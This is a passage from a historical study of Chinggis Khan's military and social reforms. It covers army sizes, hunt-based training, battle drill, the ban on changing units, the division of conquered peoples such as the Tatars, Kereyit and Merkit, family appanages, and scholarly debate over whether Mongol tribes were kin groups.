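Kitans, Jurchens and Oirat account for 24,000 of the difference of 34,000. Rashid al-Din's left wing includes 10,000 Kitans and 10,000 Jurchens, who joined the Mongols during the war against the Jin and could not have been at an assembly in 1206. His right wing includes 4,000 Oirat, one of the forest peoples whom the *Secret History* leaves out of its list. The remaining 10,000 or so may reflect growth, new units that officers formed from prisoners, or mistakes in either list. The list of 1206 is also an uncertain basis for comparison. It credits Alaqush, the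 ruler of the Önggüt, with five thousands, although his people lived beside the Jin frontier and had not been part of Temüjin's following in the way that the others had. If later editors moved some offices back to 1206, as Atwood argues, they may have moved some units too.

Onon's figure of 129,000 Mongol cavalrymen for Chinggis Khan's foreign wars is the army's total for 1227 only, and it includes Kitans and Jurchens as well as Mongols. Smith puts the army of 1211 at about 105,000 men and believes that this was every able-bodied male. He takes soldiers to be a fifth of the population, which implies about 525,000 people, though he writes 700,000. The lower figure is close to the half-million in Mongolia's 1918 census. Onon prefers a population of two million. If he is right, only about one person in fifteen was on the rolls, and the universal service described in the *Yuan shi* looks exaggerated.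 The size of the population is hard to settle because nobody counted women and children.

*The Mongol Army*, an article in the *Journal of the Royal Asiatic Society*, warns that historians like to credit famous generals with enormous armies and soon treat 100,000 men as a minimum. But Chinggis Khan's entire force at home was close to 100,000.

### Hunting as training

A hundred from one end of the country could replace a hundred from the other only if both did the same things on the same signal. Temüjin's early followers were less uniform. Before the battle of 1203, Jamuqa singled out the Uru'ut and the Mangqut, two peoples on Temüjin's side, for keeping their order as they wheeled and turned (§170). Smith infers from this that the others were less skilled, and points out that units of standard size under permanent commanders would have been easier to train than the old followings, whose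 size and membership kept changing.

The main exercise was the great winter hunt, which Juvaini describes in detail. Scouts first reported what game there was. The khan then called up several men from each ten, and the right wing, left wing and centre took their places under their usual commanders. They formed an enormous ring and closed it over one to three months, driving the animals inwards day and night. Riders told the khan how much game there was and where it had moved. When the ring was only a few miles across, the men joined ropes, hung felt over them and stood shoulder to shoulder. The khan rode in to shoot first, followed by the princes, the commanders and finally the troops. After several days, old men begged for the lives of the few remaining animals.

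If an animal broke out, there was an inquiry, and the leaders of the thousand, hundred and ten concerned could expect a beating or even death. A man who stepped ahead of the line or fell behind it also faced severe punishment. The hunters therefore spent months practising how to keep a formation many miles long, mostly out of sight of one another, under the same officers who would lead them in war. Juvaini says that war followed the same pattern.

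His account fits the courts of the 1230s to 1250s better than the poorer army of 1204. He mentions that Ögedei had a wall of wood and clay built to hold game, and in the *Secret History* (§281) Ögedei regrets building such walls. But large shared hunts were much older. The nobles who made Temüjin khan in the 1180s promised to drive game towards him, and in 1203 his beaten army hunted for food as it retreated along the Qalqa (§175).

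### The battle drill

Much of the individual training took place at home. Mongols learned to ride from about the age of three, according to Onon. Smith compares their shooting with *qabaq*, a game of the Egyptian Mamluks in which a rider galloped at a target on a pole, dropped his reins, shot once, and took up the reins again to turn away. He suggests that the hundred did the same in waves.

In Smith's reconstruction, a hundred formed five lines, one behind the other, each of two tens. Four lines were archers with little or no armour, and the fifth was heavy cavalry with lances and swords. The hundred halted about 200 yards from the enemy. The first line galloped forward, and the second followed about ten seconds later. Each archer shot once from 40 to 50 yards, close enough to pierce armour, then turned aside and rode to the back to wait for his next turn. The heavy cavalry stayed in place.

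One circuit took less than a minute. If the four light lines each attacked four times, they would shoot 4 × 22 × 4 = 352 arrows in about fifteen minutes, after which the horses would need rest. Smith gets 22 men to a line by adding an officer to each ten. Juvaini counts the officers within the tens, which would give 20 men to a line and 320 arrows.

May reconstructs a similar drill, in which about twenty men of each hundred rode forward at a time, but he thinks they shot several arrows during the charge. Smith objects that a rider who wanted to shoot twice would have had to release the first arrow from too far away to hit much. The two agree, however, that shots meant to kill came from well under 150 metres.

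No Mongol drill book survives, so Smith assembles his version from Carpini, Mamluk manuals and a sixteenth-century description of Mongols in Central Asia. His distances and timings are an informed guess. The evidence that the army knew set manoeuvres of some kind is better. Before the battle of 1204, Temüjin ordered his men to march in the "bush" formation, stand in the "lake" formation and fight the "chisel" fight (§195). Orders that short only work if the men have practised them. Onon explains the chisel as a charge by one group, then another, until the enemy line broke, which is compatible with Smith's waves.

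Attacking in waves was also risky, because a leading unit that fled instead of turning aside could ride into the units behind. Smith thinks this may be how about 1,400 Syrians beat 6,000 Mongols at Homs.

### The ban on changing units

Regular units reduced the power of chiefs even before anyone forbade men to change units. By the *Secret History*'s figures, Temüjin and Jamuqa each led 30,000 men in thirteen groups in the 1180s (§129), or about 2,300 men to a group. The totals are surely too high, but Smith is right that regimentation would have weakened the chief of such a group. If he received one thousand, he would lose more than half of his men. If he received a tümen, he would lead two thousands of his own men and eight of other people's.

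Chiefs could have regained their power if they had still been able to attract followers, as Temüjin had done when some of the Je'ureyit came over to him. Juvaini reports a law against this, which forbade anyone to leave his ten, hundred or thousand or to take refuge with another commander. The penalty for moving was death in front of the troops. A commander who took in a runaway was also severely punished, and even a prince would not accept one of the lowest rank.

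Under the ban on changing units, a herder could no longer leave a bad lord. A commander could not attract his neighbour's people by treating them more kindly, and he gained more people only if the khan gave them to him. Juvaini approves of the ban because it meant that no man could "take liberties with his commander".

Juvaini may have exaggerated how completely people obeyed the ban on leaving one's unit. A law that punishes both the runaway and his new commander suggests that people were still trying to move. The ban also carried a longer-term risk for the dynasty, because it kept the same families under the same commander and, often, later under his son. In Munkh-Erdene's account, similar hereditary divisions had outlived the Liao as independent lordships. While Chinggis Khan lived, he could appoint and dismiss the commanders, and in 1206 he could also decide which people each of them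 received.

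## How defeated peoples were shared out, 1202 to 1206

A steppe people could recover from defeat. Temüjin and his allies had routed the Merkit in the 1180s and the Tatars in 1196, yet both were strong enough in 1201 to join the alliance that made Jamuqa khan. Enough of their lords had survived for the herders to gather round them again. From 1202 Temüjin began breaking up the peoples he defeated. He killed most of the men of one and scattered most of another. Twice he let a defeated group stay together, and both times it rebelled.

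### The Tatars, 1202

After the battle, Temüjin and his kinsmen met in a tent to decide what to do with the Tatars. They agreed to kill every male taller than the linchpin of a cart, the pin that holds the wheel on its axle, and to share out the women, girls and small boys as slaves (§154).

Temüjin's half-brother Belgütei told a Tatar captive, Yeke Cheren, that the family had decided to kill the Tatar men. The Tatars barricaded themselves, and the Mongols lost many men breaking in. When the killing began, Tatars who had hidden knives in their sleeves killed more Mongols before dying. Temüjin punished Belgütei by barring him from the family's councils and having him judge quarrels and thefts outside while the others met.

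Not all the Tatars who were ordered killed died. Temüjin married two of Yeke Cheren's daughters, Yisügen and Yisüi (§155). According to Rashid al-Din, other Mongols with Tatar wives hid Tatar children, and Temüjin's brother Qasar, told to kill a thousand men, killed five hundred and hid the rest. Adults who escaped were in constant danger, and some threatened the Mongols. Yisüi's former husband slipped into a feast, and Temüjin had him beheaded, remarking that they had already measured his kind against the linchpin (§156). Another fugitive begged for food at the tent of Temüjin's mother, Hö'elün, then seized the child Tolui and drew a knife. A woman named Altani held on to him until two men came and killed him (§214).

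Some people of Tatar birth rose high. In Rashid al-Din's list of commanders, which Fan tabulates, two Tatars, including the foundling Shigi Qutuqu, lead units of a thousand, and a third leads a hundred. Fan's table marks several other units as made up of the commander's own people, but not these, so the three men probably made their careers among the Mongols without a Tatar following.

The kinsmen give only revenge for their fathers and forefathers as the reason for the killing. There may also have been a practical reason, because in 1202 Temüjin still led a coalition of separate followings and had no units of his own in which to put thousands of hostile men.

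### The Kereyit, 1203

Temüjin treated the Kereyit differently. Their warriors fought for three days in the autumn of 1203 so that Ong Khan could get away, and one of their leaders, Qadaq, admitted this to Temüjin. Temüjin spared him for it and sent him, with a hundred of the Jirgin, to serve the widow of Quyildar, a Mangqut leader who had died of a wound from the spring battle (§185). He gave another hundred Jirgin to a follower named Taqai (§186). Two herdsmen, Badai and Kishiliq, had ridden through the night that spring to warn Temüjin of Ong Khan's attack. He gave them Ong Khan's tent, with its gold vessels and servants, and some Kereyits as attendants. He also made them *darqan*, "freemen", with hereditary privileges such as keeping all the booty they took (§187).

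The victors then shared out the rest. They had enough of the Tübegen for everyone and divided the Dongqayit in less than a day, but there were not enough of the Jirgin, whom everybody wanted (§187). The Jirgin had led Ong Khan's attack in the spring, and some of them now belonged to the widow of a man who had died fighting them.

Temüjin had no blood feud with the Kereyit, whose khan had long been his patron. He also badly needed men after the spring battle, and those who had stayed with him expected a reward. A note in Golden's *I will give the people unto thee* (2000), an article on the Mongols and the Turkic peoples, summarizes the historian İsenbike Togan's view that Temüjin built his state out of his personal retinue, and that it became an "overwhelmingly popular alternative" to the Kereyit and Naiman kingdoms for people who had no standing in either. This fits Badai and Kishiliq well,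 but is harder to believe of the Kereyits they received.

### Jaqa Gambu's people

One part of the Kereyit escaped division at first. Temüjin married Ibaqa, the elder daughter of Ong Khan's younger brother Jaqa Gambu, and gave her younger sister, Sorqaqtani, to his son Tolui. In return he left Jaqa Gambu's followers together and called him the second shaft of his cart (§186). Jaqa Gambu broke away some time before 1206, though the *Secret History* gives neither a date nor a reason. Jürchedei, the leader of the Uru'ut, caught him by a trick, and the Mongols plundered his people (§208).

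The defeat of the Kereit is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because Chinggis Khan treated two parts of the same people differently in a single season. He scattered one part, and the *Secret History* mentions no later rising among them. He left the other under its own lord, Jaqa Gambu, and it rebelled within about three years. The account of the rebellion is probably true, because Jaqa Gambu was the grandfather of Möngke, whose court had no reason to invent his treason.

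But Temüjin didn't choose the two groups at random. Jaqa Gambu had already changed sides more than once. He had joined Temüjin for a while in the 1190s (§150), and later fell out with his brother and fled to the Naiman (§152). He was also still alive, whereas a Naiman guard had killed Ong Khan as he fled, and Ong Khan's son was a fugitive. Jaqa Gambu's followers may have rebelled because they were still together, or because they still had a lord to follow. Several allied peoples also stayed whole under their own lords, and most of them remained loyal.

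In 1206 Chinggis Khan gave Ibaqa to Jürchedei as a reward. He asked her to leave behind a hundred of the two hundred people and one of the two cooks she had brought as her dowry (§208).

### The Naiman and the Merkit, 1204

The Naiman ruler, Tayang Khan, died after losing to Temüjin in 1204, and his son Güchülük escaped to the west. In the *Secret History* (§196), Temüjin gathers in the Naiman people below the Altai mountains, but the text does not describe how he divided them, and the best evidence is indirect. Fan's table of commanders includes a Merkit and a Kereyit, each at the head of a hundred in the khan's own thousand, but no Naiman. Naiman country also passed to the ruling family. Rashid al-Din reports that Chinggis Khan gave his eldest son, Jochi, the land between the Altai and the Irtysh river, and when a party of Daoist monks crossed the Altai in 1221, they used a road that another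 son, Ögedei, had built. Most of the Naiman probably ended up in other people's units, on pastures that no longer belonged to them.

Temüjin kept the Naiman court's seal-keeper, an Uighur named Tatatonga, in his own service. The Uighurs were a literate Turkic people from the oases to the south-west. According to the *Yuan shi*, Temüjin's men captured Tatatonga still clutching Tayang's seal. Temüjin asked him what a seal was for, and then had him teach the Mongol princes to write their own language in Uighur letters.

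Temüjin defeated the Merkit later the same year. Their chief, Toqto'a, escaped with his sons. Another leader, Dayir Usun, surrendered and offered Temüjin his daughter Qulan as a wife (§197). Temüjin gave Töregene, the wife of one of Toqto'a's sons, to Ögedei. Töregene and Sorqaqtani, who both later became powerful, thus entered the family through the settlements of 1203 and 1204.

At first Temüjin allowed the Merkit who had submitted to stay together. Half of them broke away and fortified themselves at Taiqal. Others rose in the base camp, where the servants overpowered them. Temüjin complained that he had let them stay as one people and they had rebelled, and he divided them in every direction, down to the last one (§198). In the *Yuan shi*, Dayir Usun also submits and soon revolts.

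The Merkit case avoids one weakness of the Kereyit comparison, because Temüjin tried both treatments on the same people, first leaving them whole and then scattering them. But the Merkit who submitted had just lost a war and knew that Toqto'a was still free, so they might have been quieter a few years later even without being scattered. Temüjin had now twice seen a group he had left whole turn against him, and by 1206 sharing out former enemies had become his normal practice.

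### The blue register

At the quriltai of 1206, Chinggis Khan told Shigi Qutuqu to divide the whole people among the khan's mother, brothers and sons. Shigi Qutuqu was to separate those who lived in felt-walled tents from those who had wooden doors, and to record the shares and his legal judgments in a "blue register" (*kökö debter*), written in blue on white paper. No one, down to the khan's most distant descendants, was allowed to change what Shigi Qutuqu had settled in consultation with the khan (§203).

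In the same paragraph, Chinggis also makes Shigi Qutuqu chief judge, which fits with his job of recording the shares. Once the khan had assigned each household to a lord, a dispute over people could be settled by checking the written record of his decisions. Juvaini says the Mongols had no muster rolls, but they could still have kept a register of shares, since it needed only the names of groups and their lords, not those of individual soldiers.

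No copy of the register survives, and there are good reasons to doubt that it dates from 1206. Shigi Qutuqu's appointment as chief judge seems to belong to the 1230s, so the commission may too. According to Wikipedia's *Shigi Qutuqu*, the *Secret History* exaggerates his part in the assembly, and he may have written the work himself. His age is also disputed. Wikipedia gives his birth as about 1178, and a Turkish study, *Life and Activities of Shigi Qutuqu Noyan from Slavery to Aristocracy*, puts him in his early thirties during the war in China. Both would make him an adult in 1206, whereas Atwood's estimate would make him about ten.

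The wording of the commission also looks late. It mentions people with wooden doors, few of whom lived under Chinggis Khan's rule in 1206. Shigi Qutuqu then asks for his own share from the people of earth-walled towns, and the Mongols held few such towns before they invaded the Jin state. In 1235 and 1236 he registered the households of northern China for Ögedei, who gave many of them to the princes. Whoever wrote §203 may have placed that work thirty years too early.

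The division itself is better attested. As Fan points out, Rashid al-Din dates some commanders' attachment to a prince to "the time of the apportionment of troops", which suggests one particular occasion. Chinggis Khan could also have had the shares written down, because the scribe Tatatonga had served him since 1204, but it is doubtful that Shigi Qutuqu kept a single permanent book of them.

### The family's shares

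The *Secret History* lists what each member of the family received (§242) and the officers whom the khan placed beside them (§243). Rashid al-Din's figures are for soldiers and are mostly lower:

| Recipient | Relation to the khan | *Secret History* | Rashid al-Din | Officers in §243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hö'elün and Temüge | Mother and youngest brother | 10,000 together | 3,000 and 5,000 | Güchü, Kököchü, Jungsai, Qorqasun |
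| Jochi | Eldest son | 9,000 | 4,000 | Qunan, Möngke'ür, Kete |
| Chaghadai | Second son | 8,000 | 4,000 | Qarachar, Möngke, Idoqudai; Kökö Chos as adviser |
| Ögedei | Third son | 5,000 | 4,000 | Ilüge, Degei |
| Tolui | Fourth son | 5,000 | No separate share | Jedei, Bala |
| Kölgen | Son by Qulan | None | 4,000 | None |
| Qasar | Brother | 4,000 | 1,000 | Jebke |
| Alchidai | Nephew, son of a brother who had died | 2,000 | 3,000 | Cha'urqai |
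| Belgütei | Half-brother | 1,500 | None; he leads an ordinary thousand | None |
| Total | | 44,500 | 28,000 | |

The order mostly follows seniority among the sons. Temüge has a special place because, as the youngest brother, he stayed at his mother's hearth. Hö'elün thought the share she and Temüge received was too small but said nothing. Ögedei, the future khan, got no more than Tolui. Rashid al-Din leaves out Tolui's share because he treats the whole central army of 101,000 as Tolui's inheritance. Fan thinks Tolui had an ordinary younger son's portion, based on the 5,000 he received, and that Rashid al-Din had reason to obscure this because he worked for Tolui's descendants.

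The two columns probably describe different dates. Temüjin married Qulan in 1204, so Kölgen was at most a very small child at the time of the quriltai, and a list that gives him 4,000 soldiers must be later. The columns may also count different things, since the *Secret History* gives its figures only in "people", which could mean households.

The Secret History's totals for the family's shares, 44,500 in all, are hard to accept as numbers of soldiers. Most of the officers assigned to the family (§243) also appear among the 95 commanders of thousands (§202), so the family's people were apparently part of those 95 units. If the totals counted soldiers, the family would have received 47 per cent of the army, against 22 per cent in Rashid al-Din's figures. The khan assigned the family sixteen officers, not counting the adviser Kökö Chos. If each led one thousand, they would account for only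 16,000 of the 44,500. Rashid al-Din's numbers fit better, since he names four commanders for Jochi's 4,000 and four for Ögedei's 4,000.

The officers were there to advise the princes and probably also to watch them. Chinggis Khan said Chaghadai had a harsh nature and told Kökö Chos to stay beside the prince morning and evening and speak his mind. Several of the officers owed their careers entirely to Temüjin's household. Güchü and Kököchü were foundlings whom Hö'elün had raised, and Degei had been one of Temüjin's shepherds (§124).

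The khan's uncle Daritai, who had plundered against orders in 1202 and gone over to the Kereyit, nearly got no share. Chinggis Khan wanted him out of his sight for good. Bo'orchu, Muqali and Shigi Qutuqu objected that destroying his father's last brother would be like putting out his own hearth fire, and the khan wept and gave way (§242). In this case he put kinship ahead of service.

### Gifts and new inheritances

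By 1206 Ong Khan, Tayang, Jamuqa and Jaqa Gambu were all dead, and the division had put the people who might have gathered round their sons into other men's camps. It also changed the position of the victors. Unlike Altan and Sacha in the 1180s, most lords after 1206, apart from the allies who had kept their peoples, held followers whom the khan had given them and could take back. He took more than half of Qasar's share.

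However, the shares Chinggis Khan gave his family soon became hereditary. Historians call them appanages, a medieval European term for the portions given to a king's younger sons. The Mongol word was *ulus*, which meant a people with its herds and tents, and Fan stresses that the khan was dividing people rather than drawing borders. Pasture came with the people, generally to the west for the sons and to the east for the brothers. Chinggis Khan later ordered that one descendant of each of Qasar, Alchidai, Temüge and Belgütei should succeed him in governing the family's share (§255).

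The officers' descendants stayed too. The conqueror Timur, who ruled Central Asia in the late fourteenth century, claimed descent from Qarachar, one of the men assigned to Chaghadai. In 1236 Ögedei added Chinese households to the princes' shares, and the princes received part of their taxes. Fan's table, drawn from the *Yuan shi*, lists 62,156 households for Temüge and 47,330 for Chaghadai's family. Many of the men Möngke faced when he purged his cousins in 1251 and 1252 had inherited people, pastures and officers from the shares his grandfather Chinggis had handed out.

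## How far the old groups were really broken up

Temüjin scattered the Merkit, and according to the sources he also mixed men from some of the peoples he conquered into different units. But he left most of his allies together under their own rulers, and he let at least two followers reassemble groups that earlier wars had scattered. Textbooks often overgeneralize by saying that he mixed men of different tribes in every unit, so that nobody rode to war among his own people.

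### The list of 1206

The *Secret History* names 88 men as commanders of the 95 thousands (§202). Eighty-five of them lead one thousand each. Of the other three, Alchi leads three thousands of Onggirat, Butu leads two of Ikires, a people closely related to the Onggirat, and Alaqush leads five of Önggüt. All three are listed as *güregen*, "son-in-law", the title of men who had married into the khan's family. Alchi was the brother of Chinggis's wife Börte, so the word seems to have covered other in-laws as well. These ten thousands, about a tenth of the army on this list, therefore consisted of allied peoples who had kept their own rulers.

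The rewards described after the list suggest that a larger share of the army stayed in its old groups. Chinggis Khan tells Jürchedei to command four thousand Uru'ut (§208). He gives three thousand Ba'arin to Qorchi, a Ba'arin who had once prophesied his rise, and adds several smaller peoples to bring the command up to a tümen (§207). But in the list, Jürchedei and Qorchi each appear once, with one thousand. If both reward passages are accurate, the list is missing three Uru'ut units of a thousand and two Ba'arin ones.

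The missing thousands may be listed under junior commanders. The list includes two more Ba'arin, Naya'a and his brother Alaq, who with Qorchi would account for all three Ba'arin thousands. It also includes Bujir, whom Rashid al-Din pairs with the commander of the Uru'ut. On this reading, 17 of the 95 thousands were each drawn from a single people. Smith instead adds the new men in §207 and §239, 20,000 in all, to the 95 thousands, which probably counts the Ba'arin twice.

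At least two of the commanders on the list were dead by 1206: Quyildar of the Mangqut, and Chaqa'an Qo'a, a Negüs leader whom Jamuqa beheaded in the 1180s (§129). Their names probably stand for groups of followers that their families still led.

### Old followings and new ones

The reform of 1206 reunited two scattered groups, the Negüs and the Baya'ut. Chaqa'an Qo'a's son, Narin To'oril, told Chinggis Khan that his Negüs "brothers" were scattered among other peoples and asked to gather them. The khan agreed and said that Narin To'oril's descendants should govern them after him (§218). Önggür, one of the khan's stewards, made the same request for the Baya'ut and received a thousand of them (§213).

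Other thousands did combine people of different origins. Chinggis Khan told Degei, a shepherd, to form one from people whom nobody had yet claimed (§222). Not enough people were left for Güchügür, a carpenter, so the khan collected some from here and there. He had Güchügür share the command with Mulqalqu, a man of Jamuqa's lineage (§223). The generals Jebe and Sübe'etei each received a thousand of the people they had gathered themselves (§221).

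The makeup of a thousand seems to have depended on how its commander had joined Temüjin. The Uru'ut and the Mangqut had left Jamuqa for him in the 1180s (§130) and had fought in the front line against the Kereyit in 1203, so he had good reason to trust them as intact groups. A commander who had been a shepherd or a carpenter had no following of his own, so the khan had to find men for him.

### Sorting the army of 1227

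Rashid al-Din's list of the army at the khan's death tells us more about the ordinary soldiers. Fan tabulates the 101,000 men of the central army by commander, with the commander's own people and, for some units, the origin of the men. Combined with the *Secret History*, the table allows a rough count:

| Origin of the men | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|
| One steppe people | 30 | Onggirat 9, Oirat 4, Önggüt 4, Ikires 3, Jalayir 3, Ba'arin 3, and one each of Uru'ut, Mangqut, Baya'ut and Uriangqat |
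| One people from the Jin lands | 20 | Kitans 10, Jurchens 10 |
| Mixed, certainly or probably | 6 | The khan's own thousand, two units of guards, Sübe'etei's thousand, and the thousands of two Tatar commanders |
| Unknown | 45 | The rest |

The khan's own thousand is the clearest example of a mixed unit. The men who led its hundreds came from seven peoples, including the Merkit, Kereyit, Tatars and Tangut. The guards were mixed too, since they took recruits from the whole army. The two Tatar commanders discussed earlier probably had no Tatar following, so their men would have come from other peoples.

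Excluding the Kitan and Jurchen units, at least 30 of the remaining 81 thousands were each drawn from a single people. The share is 37 per cent if every unit of unknown makeup was mixed, and 93 per cent if none was. The true share is more likely to be near the lower end. According to the list, Muqali's three thousands contained all the Jalayir troops, yet five other Jalayir commanders led a thousand each. If the list is right about Muqali, those five must have led men of other peoples, so a commander's origin is a poor guide to the origin of his men.

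Some of the unknown thousands come from problems in the figures. Fan's table gives ten thousand men each to Qorchi and to a man named Toqta, both in the right wing. The rest of that wing comes to 27,000, if each unit of guards had a thousand men, and Rashid al-Din's total for the wing is 38,000. The figures match if Qorchi had ten thousand men, as in the *Secret History*, and Toqta had one thousand. In the left wing, the entries add up to 58,000 men against a total of 62,000. The Uru'ut have only one thousand here but four thousand in §208, which might explain most of that gap.

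The largest units drawn from a single people belonged to Chinggis Khan's in-laws. The Onggirat had three units of a thousand in the list of 1206 and nine in Rashid al-Din's list, four of which Chinggis Khan sent towards Tibet under his son-in-law Chigü. He was apparently comfortable with a bigger Onggirat force under Onggirat commanders. He was more careful with the Jurchens, and put all ten thousand of their troops under a Kitan.

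The Önggüt show the risk of leaving a people intact. According to the *Yuan shi*, some of the Önggüt who had opposed their ruler Alaqush's alliance with the Mongols killed him and his eldest son during the war against the Jin. Chinggis Khan did not scatter the Önggüt afterwards, but kept Alaqush's family in power and married his daughter Alaqai into it. In 1236 Ögedei assigned Alaqai 20,000 households in northern China, more than some of the khan's male relatives received.

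### What were the old groups?

Whether Chinggis Khan broke up "tribes" also depends on what held the Kereyit or the Merkit together. In the conventional account, a tribe was a federation of clans, whose members believed they shared an ancestor, and a state arose by overcoming these loyalties. Atwood (2015), in *The Administrative Origins of Mongolia's 'Tribal' Vocabulary*, describes how scholars have disagreed about when this happened in Mongolia. The Soviet Mongolist Boris Vladimirtsov thought that a feudal order replaced the clan order as the Mongol Empire rose. The American historian of Inner Asia Owen Lattimore argued that tribal society lasted until the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) ruled Mongolia from China.

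The anthropologist David Sneath argued in *The Headless State* (2007) that the kin-based tribe was a product of colonial thinking, and that what scholars called tribes were aristocratic houses, like the Habsburgs. A herder could be a subject of such a house without being related to it.

According to the *Secret History*, when Temüjin defeated Sacha's people, the Jürkin, he destroyed their *oboq*, or lineage, but made their *irgen*, or people, his own subjects (§139). Önggür's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a group's name recorded its ancestry. His father belonged to the khan's own lineage, the Kiyan (§120), but Önggür called the Baya'ut his brothers, and Rashid al-Din lists him as a Baya'ut.

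The Turkologist Peter Golden replied in a review that if administrative units had come first, there must have been a state before there were tribes, which he thought very unlikely. He pointed to *ayimaq*, which modern dictionaries translate as both "tribe" and "administrative unit". Atwood therefore looked at how medieval writers used the word. It appears only twice in the *Secret History*. In the story of Yisüi's former husband, who slipped into a Mongol gathering, Temüjin tells everyone to stand with his own *ayimaq* so that the stranger will be left standing alone (§156). This works if every man belongs to one group and knows which, so the groups could have been military units or the servants of different lords. The second passage lists eleven peoples, including Russians and Hungarians, whom Sübe'etei was to attack (§262), and uses *ayimaq* as one of three nouns strung together. In other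 medieval texts, the word describes groups of palace ladies, soldiers, demons and ants.

Atwood makes a good case that ayimaq meant a division created from above, and that reading "tribe" into §156 is a mistake. But many of his parallels come from Buddhist literature, whose authors had little reason to write about herders' families. The gathering in §156 also took place in 1202, two years before Temüjin divided his army into thousands, so any military units there must have been an older kind, unless the author described the gathering with a later word. People can also care a great deal about descent without having a word for "tribe".

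Two reviewers of Sneath's book defended the importance of kinship among the nomads. Khazanov (2010), in *Review of David Sneath, The Headless State*, argued that the nomads themselves described their societies in terms of common descent, real or fictitious. He conceded that these ideas had apparently weakened by Chinggis Khan's time, and that scholars disagree about how much. He also complained that Sneath never explained when or how the aristocratic houses arose. Kradin (2013), in a review also titled *The Headless State*, called it strange to deny that medieval Mongols had clans. One of his arguments is that the Buryats, a Mongol people in Siberia, still do favours for their cousins in a way that Russians don't, but that is weak evidence about the year 1200. His stronger point is that earlier scholars never denied the importance of aristocrats; powerful families and strong kinship ties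 can exist in the same society.

In Rashid al-Din's account, descent still mattered to the Mongols a century after the quriltai of 1206. "There is not one among them who does not know his tribe and lineage," he writes, in a passage that Munkh-Erdene quotes. The passage is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinggis Khan destroyed such identities. It doesn't prove that the lineages were real, because people can learn a genealogy invented for them.

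Munkh-Erdene's account of the Liao divisions offers a third view, in which there was no tribal order for Chinggis Khan to destroy, and the names of the old divisions survived only as labels for people who no longer had a common government. This view also answers Khazanov's complaint, since the aristocrats would have descended from the divisions' hereditary commanders. However, nobody can trace most of the peoples of 1200 back to a particular division.

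If the danger to Chinggis Khan lay in common ancestry, nine thousand Onggirat together should have worried him more than anyone else in the army. If it lay in ambitious lords with their own followers, he could remove a lord or make him an ally by marrying into his family. His treatment of the defeated khans and of his in-laws fits the second explanation better. But lords don't explain everything, because the Negüs had lost their leader about twenty years before Narin To'oril asked for them, and he still expected to know who they were and where to find them. He also stood to gain a following, so his talk of brothers may have been partly a claim to subjects.

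### From army units to peoples

The thousands soon began to resemble the groups they had replaced. Because of the ban on changing units, the children of people whom Chinggis Khan had thrown together would usually have grown up under one lord, sharing pastures and memories of the same campaigns.

Some of these units eventually gave rise to peoples. Persian writers translated *mingghan* as *hazara*, from the Persian word for a thousand, and the Hazara of Afghanistan probably owe their name to it. In the fourteenth century, the strongest groups in western Central Asia included the Barlas, the Jalayir, the Arlat and the Suldus. Chinggis Khan had promoted men from all four peoples, among them Qarachar, Muqali and Bo'orchu. Few of the original soldiers can have been related to these officers, so many families had probably taken the name of their commander's people.

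By the fifteenth century, the Mongols in Mongolia were organized into tümens and smaller units called *otog*. The Qing divided these into banners (*khoshuu*), each under a hereditary prince. Munkh-Erdene points out that the Jalaid, Dörbed, Naiman and Keshigten each went from being one otog to being one banner under the same noble family. Modern scholars nevertheless call them tribes before the change and banners after it. The name Keshigten comes from *keshig*, the khan's guard, so this "tribe" was named after a body of soldiers.

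These units are examples of the closed communities that Atwood finds throughout Mongolian history. He calls them appanage communities because they combined a nobleman's hereditary authority with their members' exclusive rights to pasture and other resources. Bass, in *They call out to their dead devils!*, describes how this worked in Ordos, a region of Inner Mongolia in the bend of the Yellow River. The members of a banner paid for its Buddhist temples and for ceremonies at its sacred cairns, which tied them to the land and to their prince's ancestor, Chinggis Khan. But the evidence for this model is richest after about 1850, so the model describes the banners better than the thousands of 1206.

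Small groups in Ordos also kept their own identities for a long time inside a larger unit. The Qatagin bear the name of a Mongol lineage that joined Jamuqa's alliance in 1201 (§141). They numbered about a hundred households, kept their genealogy secret and had their own religious leader, the "black master". They admitted outsiders only by marriage. Another small group, the Erküüt, refused to visit the banner's temples or worship at its cairns, and regarded Chinggis Khan only as a national hero. Their neighbours called them heretics.

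Atwood treats the Qatagin as an exception that confirms his model, since small groups like theirs had no legal standing and a strong banner government could overrule them. Bass replies that exceptions support the model less as more of them turn up, and that shared ritual could hold a community together without a nobleman or a territory. The details about the Erküüt come from one man, an uncle of a banner prince, who admitted that he knew little of their religion. The missionary Antoine Mostaert interviewed him in Beijing and published the account in 1934. The name Qatagin does not prove that its bearers descended from the enemies of 1201, but a name from before the empire could still bring a hundred families together seven centuries later.

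Chinggis Khan did not finish mixing the population. Fan concludes that under Ögedei, armies of men from different lineages broke up the old affiliations further. The mixing did not stop new attachments from forming around the commanders. By the 1340s lords in Central Asia were setting up and removing khans, much as the Mongol nobles of the 1180s had hoped to control Temüjin. But they still chose their khans from his descendants. Timur, who came from the Barlas, never took the title of khan. For most of his reign he kept a descendant of Chinggis Khan on the throne and ruled in that khan's name.

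## Companions and the rule of loyalty to one's lord

Since so many of the old groups stayed together, Chinggis Khan could not rely on mixed units alone to keep men loyal to him, so he also relied on men who had chosen to serve him. He met the first of them, Bo'orchu, as a boy, while chasing thieves who had taken eight of his family's horses. Bo'orchu left his milk pails in the grass, gave Temüjin a fresh horse and rode with him for three days to get the horses back, without telling his own father. When Temüjin offered him some of the horses, he refused, because he had come to help a friend in trouble and his father had plenty (§§90–93). After Temüjin married, he sent for Bo'orchu, who again left home without telling his father (§95).

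### What a companion promised

A nökör rode with his lord, fought for him, did whatever work the household needed and warned him of danger. In return the lord protected him, fed and clothed him, and gave him a share of the booty. The *Secret History* describes the lord's side most concretely in its account of a groom who deserted his master in 1203. The groom's wife scolded him, reminding him of the gold-embroidered clothes and good food his master had given him (§188).

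The bond differed from the other ties between men on the plateau in how it began and how it could end:

| Tie | How it began | What it demanded | Could a man end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsman | Birth | Help in feuds and common defence | No, but he could camp elsewhere |
| Sworn brother (anda) | An oath and gifts between equals | Mutual help, without obedience | In practice, yes |
| Companion (nökör) | The man's own choice and the lord's consent | Service and obedience | Yes, if the lord died or failed him |
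| Hereditary servant (*bo'ol*) | Birth, capture or a father's gift | Service, from his descendants too | No |

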